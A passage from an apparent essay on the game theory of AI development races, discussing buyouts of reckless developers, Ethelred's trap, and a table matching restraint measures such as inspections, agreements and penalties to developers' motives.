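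Rivals could instead pay a reckless developer to stop, or buy it. In the example of five developers, the four members would gain 1.5 points each, or 6 in total, if the outsider held back, while a dominator would give up only 1. The members could therefore compensate a dominator for its loss and still come out ahead. A takeover would also leave fewer competitors, which in some cases reduced the risk in models of AI races.

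Paying for restraint risks rewarding those who threaten to be reckless. A moderate might pose as a dominator to get the money. Baliga and Sjöström describe a related problem as Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave. The payment strengthens the other side, which makes it a bigger threat. Buying the company outright avoids this, although its founders can use the proceeds to start another.

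### Matching the measure to the motive

Some of these measures change what a reckless developer does, while others only stop moderates from reacting to it.

| Measure | Sources of recklessness it can affect |
|---|---|
| Talk | None, but it calms moderates |
| Inspections | Optimism, if they produce evidence of danger |
| Resilience | A large prize, when the motive is fear of coming second |
| Agreement that everyone must sign | A large prize or love of being first, if the developer still prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race |
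| Agreement with a lower threshold | None, but it stops one refusal from blocking the rest |
| Threat of sabotage | Optimism about accidents or a large prize, if sabotage is likely to work |
| Penalty for cutting safety | Optimism, a large prize or taste for risk, if the penalty is large enough |
| Buyout | A large prize, when the motive is money |

A reckless developer that loves being first will sometimes sign an agreement that takes effect only if everyone joins. For example, if it gives its lead a weight of one half, it values mutual restraint at 2 and a mutual race at only 0.5. A developer that is optimistic enough about the danger will refuse because it prefers the race. Proposing such an agreement first could therefore help the others learn which kind of reckless rival they face. If the rival refused, they could lower the number of developers required to join.
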